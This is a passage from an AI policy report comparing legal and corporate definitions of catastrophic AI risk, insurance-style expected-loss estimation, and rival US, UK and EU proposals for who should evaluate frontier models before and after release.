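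New York's RAISE Act uses the same test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 defined the threshold more narrowly in some ways and more broadly in others. One draft, according to a California Assembly analysis, set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50 but counted damage to "rights in money or property", which is probably wider than damage to property. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose one attacker disables ten water utilities over a month and does $200 million of damage at each. The attacks exceed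 the threshold if they count as one scheme that did $2 billion of damage, but each falls well short if they count as separate incidents.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a far higher threshold. It counts a harm as severe only if the harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that its safety measures also address many lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

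OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident, and it covers the same four risks that the EU makes mandatory. A blackout that caused $100 billion of damage would be 100 times this framework's financial threshold but below the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the higher threshold may change.

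| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | No |
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |

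Other developers tend to be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" and include no condition an outsider could check. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

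### What falls outside

The state definitions exclude some disasters because of how they happen. A criminal group could use a model to black out a region for a week, at a cost of $10 billion, with a member approving each step. The attack would have human oversight, and the model would be obeying its user. On a plain reading, it would fit none of the three kinds of conduct, so the risk of such an attack wouldn't be "catastrophic" however much damage it did. Booz Allen's testers worked in much the same way, approving a model's riskier actions in the laboratory factory.

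Deaths caused by an accidental error can also fall outside a definition that requires a weapon, an attack or a model escaping human control. For example, a model that schedules pumps could mistakenly leave a hospital without water, and 60 patients could die without any of those conditions being met.

Job losses fail almost every condition. Suppose 100,000 junior workers each earn $10,000 a year less because of AI. Together they lose $1 billion a year, but no single incident causes the loss, and future wages are unlikely to count as property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a broader term, "economic damage". If five million people each lost $50,000 a year, the total of $250 billion would be large enough. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks, and one is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual job losses would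 qualify only if OpenAI regarded the damage to people's careers as beyond repair.

### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology, uses the term "orphan risks" for important risks that companies' safety frameworks aren't set up to address. His Future of Being Human paper, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He spent two days producing a first version with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then three days rewriting it alone. Readers have some reason for caution because Anthropic is one of the companies he compares, but they can check his main example against OpenAI's documents.

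Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". Persuasion is an example. OpenAI tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped persuasion and left it to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Much of it returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy the new laws. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

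He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Gradual job losses score poorly on all four. Economists disagree about how to measure them, each case is small, and an outside auditor can't attribute them to one model. A developer that held back a model to protect jobs would lose customers to competitors that didn't. Persuasion was removed and later returned, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a category for employment.

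Other institutions may monitor risks that AI companies leave out of their frameworks. Labour ministries track unemployment, and the Bank of England tests banks against AI-related shocks, though neither can see what a model does before its release. A company may also include a risk in its framework before it has a way to measure it. OpenAI's legal framework covers four risks. The company estimates the probability and severity of three of them, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to the fourth, manipulation.

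### Why a law might leave them out

A narrow legal definition makes it easier for developers to know in advance whether a duty applies, and for courts to decide afterwards whether a developer broke the law. Investigators can count the deaths from an attack, but they would struggle to agree on how many bookkeepers lost work because of one model, as the dispute over young workers' employment shows. A broad definition might also penalise a developer simply because its product saves firms a lot of labour.

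California's legislature also wanted certainty about who the law covers. When the state reviews its definition of a frontier developer, it must consider whether companies can tell beforehand that they qualify and whether outsiders can verify that they do.

Another argument is that gradual harm leaves time to respond. A government that sees junior hiring fall can pay for training or change its taxes. The argument is stronger for jobs than for dependence on AI, which is easy to reverse at first but much harder once experienced operators have retired. A legislature could also keep its definition of catastrophe narrow and still ask developers for data on slower harms, since publishing usage figures costs far less than delaying a model.

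### Expected losses

A threshold can't show whether many small harms are worse than one large harm that will probably never happen. Assessors compare the two with the expected yearly loss, which is the average over a very long run of years:

expected yearly loss = sum over all scenarios of (attempts per year × chance of success × loss if successful)

model's contribution = expected yearly loss with the model − expected yearly loss without it

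The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 20 attempts a year on individual utilities, and each success costs $200 million. A new model raises their chance of success per attempt from 1% to 3%. Attackers also try to bring down a regional grid once every ten years, with the same chances of success, so the yearly probability of a grid failure rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. A grid failure would cost $100 billion.

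| Scenario | Expected yearly loss without the model | With the model | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on single utilities | $40 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Grid failure | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Total | $140 million | $420 million | $280 million |

The grid failure makes up about 70% of the model's contribution, even though it would happen only about once in 330 years with the model in use. Its annual probability is also the least certain input. If the model raised that probability to 0.15% instead of 0.3%, the contribution from the grid would be $50 million, and at 1% it would be $900 million.

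Waiting for evidence doesn't help much in estimating the chance of a grid failure. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance of 50 years without a failure is 95%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is still 86%, so an assessor who saw no failure in that time could barely tell which rate was right. The smaller attacks are easier to learn about, because an assessor would expect two successes in a decade without the model and six with it.

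The model might also change the number of attempts. If it made attacks cheaper and attempts on utilities doubled to 40 a year, the expected loss would rise to $240 million, six times the baseline. If the model helped defenders more than attackers and the chance of success fell to 0.5%, the expected loss from 20 attempts would drop to $20 million, and the model would have reduced expected losses.

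The average also doesn't reflect how people would experience the loss. A country could easily set aside $300 million a year, but the grid failure would cost nothing in almost every year and $100 billion in one. Under the state laws, only the size of each incident matters. An attack on a single utility would cost a fifth of California's threshold, so such attacks would not count however often they succeeded.

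### How insurers price what has never happened

An insurer normally estimates these inputs from past claims. For house fires it has thousands, but for an AI-assisted grid failure it has none.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss. The total is

total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from event N

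where N, the number of events in the period, is itself random. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many events there are, the average total is the average number of events times the average loss, which is what the expected-loss formula calculates for each scenario. To use it, an analyst has to know what the events are. A doctor who worries that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage looks like and needs only its frequency. With frontier AI, some of the possible events may not have occurred to anyone.

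*Dark Speculation* sorts events into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. In the example, an analyst who counts only events that have happened would include the attacks on utilities but leave out the grid event, missing $300 million of the $420 million. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed scenarios, so that fewer events go unimagined, and insurance underwriters to estimate the scenarios' probabilities and costs. They recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other.

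The US already estimates losses from terrorist attacks that have not happened. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In a yearly "data call", the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and insurers estimate what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

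The scenarios are specific enough for an insurer to look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. *Dark Speculation* reproduces one in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario also gives the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurer estimates the property damage, lost business and medical claims, then works out how much it would pay and how much the government would.

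In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the cloud service is back within 168 hours (one week). The estimated losses depend heavily on this assumption, because a business that can survive one week offline might not survive three.

The most relevant published figure for critical infrastructure comes from a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that released a large amount of radioactive material and caused more than $240 billion in losses. That is within the range of OpenAI's "severe harm". It isn't a good estimate for a cyberattack that only cuts off power, because contamination can make land and buildings unusable long after power is restored.

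Insurers' figures also leave out uninsured losses. For example, if a blackout cost each of 1,000 businesses $50,000 a day for three days, and their policies started paying after the first day, the businesses would lose $150 million but the insurers would pay only $100 million. Households and public services may have no cover. An assessor estimating the cost to society has to add these uninsured losses.

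The exercise is cheap and covers many insurers. The terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year to run, and an estimated 700 or more insurers took part in 2017, when participation became compulsory for all but the smallest. Lloyd's of London voluntarily runs similar exercises, and 57 firms took part in 2023.

### Objections to the insurance approach

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities would be invented. The terrorism exercise does little to answer this, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Its record therefore supports only the last input in the formula. Carpenter and colleagues reply that scenarios are useful even with noisy estimates, because people who work through a disaster in detail notice countermeasures they could take now. They also expect underwriters to restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible stories.

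The first reply is convincing for a utility deciding whether to buy spare transformers, because spares would be useful across a wide range of probabilities. It is less convincing for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because plausible inputs put the grid's contribution anywhere from $50 million to $900 million a year. The second reply depends on underwriters estimating probabilities, which would be a new task rather than a continuation of the terrorism exercise.

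Unlike hurricanes, attackers also adapt. If power companies strengthen their defences, attackers may turn to water utilities, and one successful attack may inspire others. The simplest version of the model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, which fits such attackers badly, though the paper notes that more complicated models exist. Terrorists adapt too, but insurers can still estimate the damage from a given attack. Carpenter and colleagues also note that losses from an AI-enabled cyberattack or bioweapon would resemble those insurers already study in scenarios without AI. A week without power costs roughly the same whether a person or an AI model found the vulnerability. Adaptation therefore mainly makes it harder to estimate how often attacks will be attempted and how often they will succeed, and assessors would have to revise those estimates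 as AI models and defences change.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, raises a different difficulty in a comment on government support for cyber insurance. The terrorism programme revived a type of cover that insurers had stopped selling, whereas cyber insurers are still selling but worry about losses accumulating across many customers at once. Most cyberattacks on US companies also probably aren't terrorism. This is a strong argument against copying the government guarantee, but a weaker one against the scenario exercise, which the Treasury could run without promising to pay anyone.

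Accumulation is also a problem for insurance against AI failures. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that reliance on a few model providers could produce correlated losses. An insurer can pay for one customer's outage from the other customers' premiums, but not if a shared model fails for all of them at once. GovAI thinks cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be global and trigger further catastrophes, so a scenario confined to one group of data centres might be far too small.

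Like the state laws, insurance scenarios describe events with a date and a place, so they miss harms that have neither, such as a fall in junior hiring. The agencies that pay unemployment benefits could model a slower scenario by estimating their claims if hiring in jobs exposed to AI fell by a fifth over three years. This would still miss many of the people affected, because graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim benefits.

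## Who should carry out the assessments?

An assessor estimating how much danger a model adds for water utilities has to know how often attacks using the model succeed, how often attackers attempt them, and how long a town's stored water would last. A model tester can measure the success rate, an intelligence agency may know something about the frequency of attempts, and the utility can work out how long the water would last from its own records. Several organisations therefore have to contribute, and companies and lawmakers disagree about which should be in charge.

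### What an assessor needs

An assessor would ideally have six things:

1. Access to the model, including a version with its safeguards switched off.
2. Data on the system the model affects, such as payrolls or pump logs.
3. Expertise in both the model and that system.
4. Security clearance, because intelligence on attackers and details of weak points in infrastructure are often secret.
5. Independence from the developer and from anyone else who gains from a particular answer.
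6. Power to act on the result, for example by delaying a release or ordering a utility to store more water.

The ratings below are rough, since organisations of the same type differ a lot.

| Candidate | Model access | Data on the affected system | Expertise | Clearance | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full | Usage records | In models | Some staff | None | Over their own models |
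| Government AI institutes | Mostly by agreement | Little | In models | Yes | From developers, less so from ministers | In the EU only |
| Sector regulators and operators | As customers | Yes | In plants and firms | Some staff | Partial | Over the sector, not the model |
| Statistical agencies and central banks | Little | Yes | In economics and finance | Some staff | Strong | Central banks, over banks |
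| Private auditors | If the developer grants it | Little | Varies | Few staff | Weak if the developer pays | None |
| Insurers | Little | Claims and policies | In pricing losses | Few staff | Partial | Can refuse cover |

No candidate has all six. The better a candidate's access to the model, the less it knows about the infrastructure or jobs the model affects. Their powers also differ. A water regulator can require a utility to keep a crew on call to run its equipment by hand, but it can't delay a model's release. The developer can, but it doesn't know how many utilities lack such a crew.

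### Who tests models now

In the US, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing or approval requirement.

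The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The order also provides no new money.

NIST, which has only a consulting role under the order, runs the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (The Decoder) reports that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the centre test models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take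 part, and some testing can be classified.

CAISSI focuses on national security. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject and Scale built the test, and that Scale says it could repeat this arrangement in other fields. A version for power or water would be useful but would still measure only the first link in the chain.

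The UK's AISI also tests models before release, but only with the developers' consent, because no UK law requires them to cooperate. It can publish its findings but can't stop a release. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Joint tests avoid duplicated work, and a joint conclusion is harder to dismiss as one country's policy.

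The EU has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

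The Commission has hired outside help because it lacks some of the expertise. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that the Commission awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and to the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI. All three are working on loss of control, meaning AI that evades human oversight. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The Commission probably wanted METR for that experience, but hiring it means that regulators and the companies they regulate draw on the same small group of experts.

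The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule most in fields with the fewest experts. An evaluator who knows both frontier models and pumping stations, for example, would be hard to find. A developer that concludes its model poses no systemic risk to economic security also has no reason under the Code to commission an outside test of that risk.

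### The rival proposals in the US

The main proposals differ over whether the government or private firms should do the testing, and over who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Compulsory? | Who could stop a release | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | NSA with other agencies | No | Nobody, under the order | Cyberattacks |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | No | Not specified | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical threats |
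| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | The government, for a limited time | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Yes | The government | Weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes without human oversight, loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Yes | A federal judge | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

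Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers are helpful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

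The best argument for the NSA is that its staff are cleared to see intelligence on what foreign hackers are planning, without which an assessor can only guess at the number of attacks. But the bill, which generally makes release depend on following the NSA's recommendations, also lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. If the NSA had too few testers, models would reach the public unreviewed, and reviews of the most complicated models would be the most likely to run late.

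The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, instead relies on private firms for two checks. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess whether the framework is good enough. The second check is much more demanding, because a company could pass the first by following a weak framework.

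The Commerce Department would license the verifiers. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That would give verifiers a reason to report problems. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete and refine their methods. King similarly argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon be out of date.

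ARI objects that the bill lets the developer decide initially whether to release a dangerous model, and the developer has a strong incentive to do so, although the government could halt the model later. Under ARI's own proposal, as described by the Miami Herald, CAISSI would lead on mandatory requirements, a permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce them, and companies would have to pass a review to qualify for government contracts. The contract requirement is clever because the government can already choose its suppliers, but it would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to private firms.

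Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill under which private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could then request a halt, which only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

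States have legislated ahead of Congress. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. The Illinois legislature went further with SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that this bill, unlike the California and New York laws, requires independent third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on AI, so Congress could replace the Illinois audits before anyone learns much from them.

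On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves. Two auditors could approve two models after completely different tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, which is a reasonable question given the lack of a common standard, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

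These are all national or state measures. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20 in August that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders". An attacker can use a model tested only in America, or not tested at all, against a British bank, which is a good argument for international testing. Sharing results would be easier than agreeing on a single tester, since the NSA is unlikely to open its classified benchmark to twenty governments.

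### Whether the proposals cover economic effects

The US proposals mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would cover damage to infrastructure if an attack caused it and the damage was large enough, but they would generally not cover a model that failed in a control room or reduced junior hiring.

The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same threshold as California, but its definition of property explicitly excludes "the loss of value of equity". A model that caused a stock market crash would not count as a catastrophic risk for that reason alone, however large the losses.

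Economic benefits, however, could affect the verdict. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk mitigation is acceptable if the anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A developer could presumably count billions of dollars in extra output as a benefit. The lost wages of workers the model replaced would not count as a catastrophic risk, so a verifier could weigh the model's economic gains against its security risks but leave out its economic harms. A verifier would also need an economist to check the developer's estimate of the gains, since Acemoglu's and Amodei's forecasts differ so widely.

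The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, comes closest to measuring economic effects. It would direct the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions on AI use and adoption to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The answers would help in estimating AI's effect on jobs, but they would cover AI in general rather than individual models and would have no consequences for developers.

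The "Super Intelligence Force", a federal coordinating group that Trump announced in October, may take a broader look. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group will consult critical infrastructure providers, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Gottheimer has also named workforce effects as a possible subject for legislation in the next Congress.

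### Can developers assess themselves, or pay someone to do it?

Developers know their models best, and no serious proposal excludes them. But a developer that finds its own model too dangerous loses sales, and the employees who assess it may own shares in the company. Anthropic (2026), itself a developer, states in its *Advanced AI Framework* that self-assessment isn't enough.

Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from each of four developers. If a harsh report makes one of them switch to another evaluator, the evaluator loses a quarter of its income, even if its contract says payment doesn't depend on the findings. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises Anthropic's draft bill for allowing such payments.

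Anthropic's own framework contains better safeguards than a ban on fees tied to results. It warns against "evaluator shopping", where companies pick the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, while developers could pay into a common fund. An evaluator would then lose nothing by writing a harsh report. The framework presents these as options, and news reports of the draft bill mention only that a fee can't depend on the outcome. If the bill lacks random assignment and a common fund, adding them would be the most useful amendment.

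The framework would also let evaluators see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish their disagreements with it. Publication is important because it lets other experts judge the evaluator as well as the developer.

Some developers have promised more access than any law requires. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators on site could see how a company uses its models internally, which a test shortly before release would miss. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover such uses "behind closed doors". But people who share an office for a year tend to become friends, so it would be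 sensible to rotate the evaluators.

### Can governments do it?

A government institute avoids the problem of fees, but it needs people who could earn far more at a developer. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029. It would also give the centre a basis in law, which it currently lacks, making it harder for a future administration to close. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed raising the budget of CISA, the agency that helps utilities defend themselves, by roughly 3% in 2027, to about $2.68 billion.

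Political direction is the harder problem, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, ten days after the order that promised a voluntary approach, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the US approach as volatile, and Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis.

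Some restriction on the models may well have been justified. But CAISI belongs to the same department, so a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards removed has to trust the department not to use the results against the developer for unrelated reasons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply.

Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit the government's discretion. An agency might have to go to court for any remedy, or act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. These limits would protect a developer from a hostile minister, but the second would also prevent an agency from acting on a danger that it had found and the evaluator had missed. Requiring court orders, with a fast timetable, seems a better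 compromise than barring the agency from using its own evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness in the June order. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, so this arrangement would protect the evaluations from developers' financial influence better than from political pressure.

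### Will operators reveal their weaknesses?

A water company that admits its control server has a default password risks a fine, a lawsuit and, if the information leaks, an attack. Its safest course may be to answer a survey vaguely. It can also have commercial reasons to stay silent if competitors or insurers might see its answers.

Legal protection would help persuade companies to disclose more. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects them from some liability, privacy and antitrust claims when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft would renew the act. But many facts needed to assess dependence on AI are arguably neither vulnerabilities nor incidents. For example, a company might still not disclose that it has too few staff who can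 run pumps by hand.

Storing assessment results in one place also creates a new target for attackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may go after federal systems that hold sensitive model details and data on cyber threats. Under the June order, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and a list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an intruder.

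An assessor can reduce the amount of sensitive information it holds by asking companies for less detail. For example, each of 50 water utilities could calculate its own safety margin for an AI outage and report only whether it is positive or negative. If 12 report a negative margin, the regulator knows that those 12 might be unable to maintain their water supply, without holding details of every utility's tanks. The regulator would still need to inspect a few utilities at random, because a company could report a false result. The Bank of England makes a similar compromise in its cyber stress tests by publishing general themes instead of each firm's results.

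### Dividing the work

One way to combine the candidates' strengths would be to give the developer, an AI institute and a sector body one step each. For an attack on water utilities, it might work like this:

1. The developer supplies the model, its own test results and records of attempted misuse.
2. An AI institute repeats the important tests and measures how often attacks succeed against realistic defences.
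3. The water regulator combines that success rate with intelligence on attackers and the utilities' own figures, and estimates how many people would lose their water and for how long.

Parts of this already exist. The Bank of England uses AISI's cyber results in its scenarios for the financial system, which is the closest to a working example. RAND Europe and AISI are developing their framework for UK infrastructure with operators and regulators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent check between the developer and the agencies that decide. But none of the US proposals described here would have sector bodies estimate a model's effects, so the third step has no obvious sponsor in Washington.

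The order of the steps also matters. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because it reads like a list of obligations but is in fact a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". The same criticism would apply if a government told the water regulator to estimate effects before anyone had arranged for it to see the test results.

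Each hand-off could fail. For example, the developer might give the institute a different model from the one customers get, as happened in AISI's first tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The institute should confirm which version it tested and repeat a few tests on the released version.

The second hand-off could fail because of secrecy. Under the June order, the government shares its classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that provision doesn't mention sector regulators. A state water regulator with no cleared staff might learn only that a model is "covered", and not whether it can get past a particular firewall or whether it needs an expert's help to do so.

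Uncertainty can also disappear on the way. Suppose that the institute finds a success rate of 5–20% per attempt. The water regulator expects 10–40 attempts a year, each costing $50–200 million if it succeeds. The expected yearly loss is then

lowest: 0.05 × 10 × $50 million = $25 million

highest: 0.20 × 40 × $200 million = $1.6 billion

If each organisation passes on only a middle value (10%, 20 attempts and $100 million), the final report gives a loss of $200 million, and the reader cannot tell that the true figure could be anywhere from an eighth of that to eight times as much. Passing on the ranges takes no extra work, but officials often ask for one number.

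The institute would have much less to do in assessing effects on jobs, because testing a model provides little information about hiring. The developer would instead give usage records to a statistical agency, which would match them with payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already done this with Anthropic's published data, but they depended on Anthropic's choice of what to publish and how to classify it. The comparison would be more reliable if developers were legally required to provide the same figures every quarter and give advance notice of any change in definitions. The agency could also keep counting customers who switched developers by combining data from competing developers, without showing them each other's figures.

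The last hand-off, from the sector body to whoever can act on the model, may be the hardest to fix. A water regulator that expects a model to cause outages can order utilities to prepare, but under the American AI Security Act the NSA would make recommendations about the model, and under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Department could go to court over it. Neither agency would have to ask the water regulator first. A simple improvement would be to require the agency that decides on a model to request estimates from the affected sectors and to explain in writing why it accepted or rejected them.

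## When should an assessment be made, and what should follow from it?

The right time for an assessment depends on the effect being assessed, and most effects need more than one assessment. A week before a model's release, for example, a water regulator can find out how well the model attacks a test network, but not how many utilities will come to rely on it. The regulator can count those utilities a year later, but by then some may have let their experienced operators go.

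| Effect | Before release | During a limited release | After general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | Success rates on test ranges | Real flaws in partners' software, and how fast they fix them | Actual attacks and outages |
| Dependence | Whether the model warns users when its data feed fails | How a few operators use it | How many services rely on it, and whether staff can still take over |
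| Jobs | Estimates of exposure | Time saved at selected firms | Adoption, hiring and pay |

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Assessors can estimate exposure before a release, but the gap in young workers' employment did not show clearly in payroll data until more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

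Some effects are easier to reverse than others. Within hours, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, which stops attackers from using it. But switching it off doesn't bring back a pump operator who has retired, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have been released.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release is a partial way out of the dilemma. Two developers tried it in 2026, both for security reasons.

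Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

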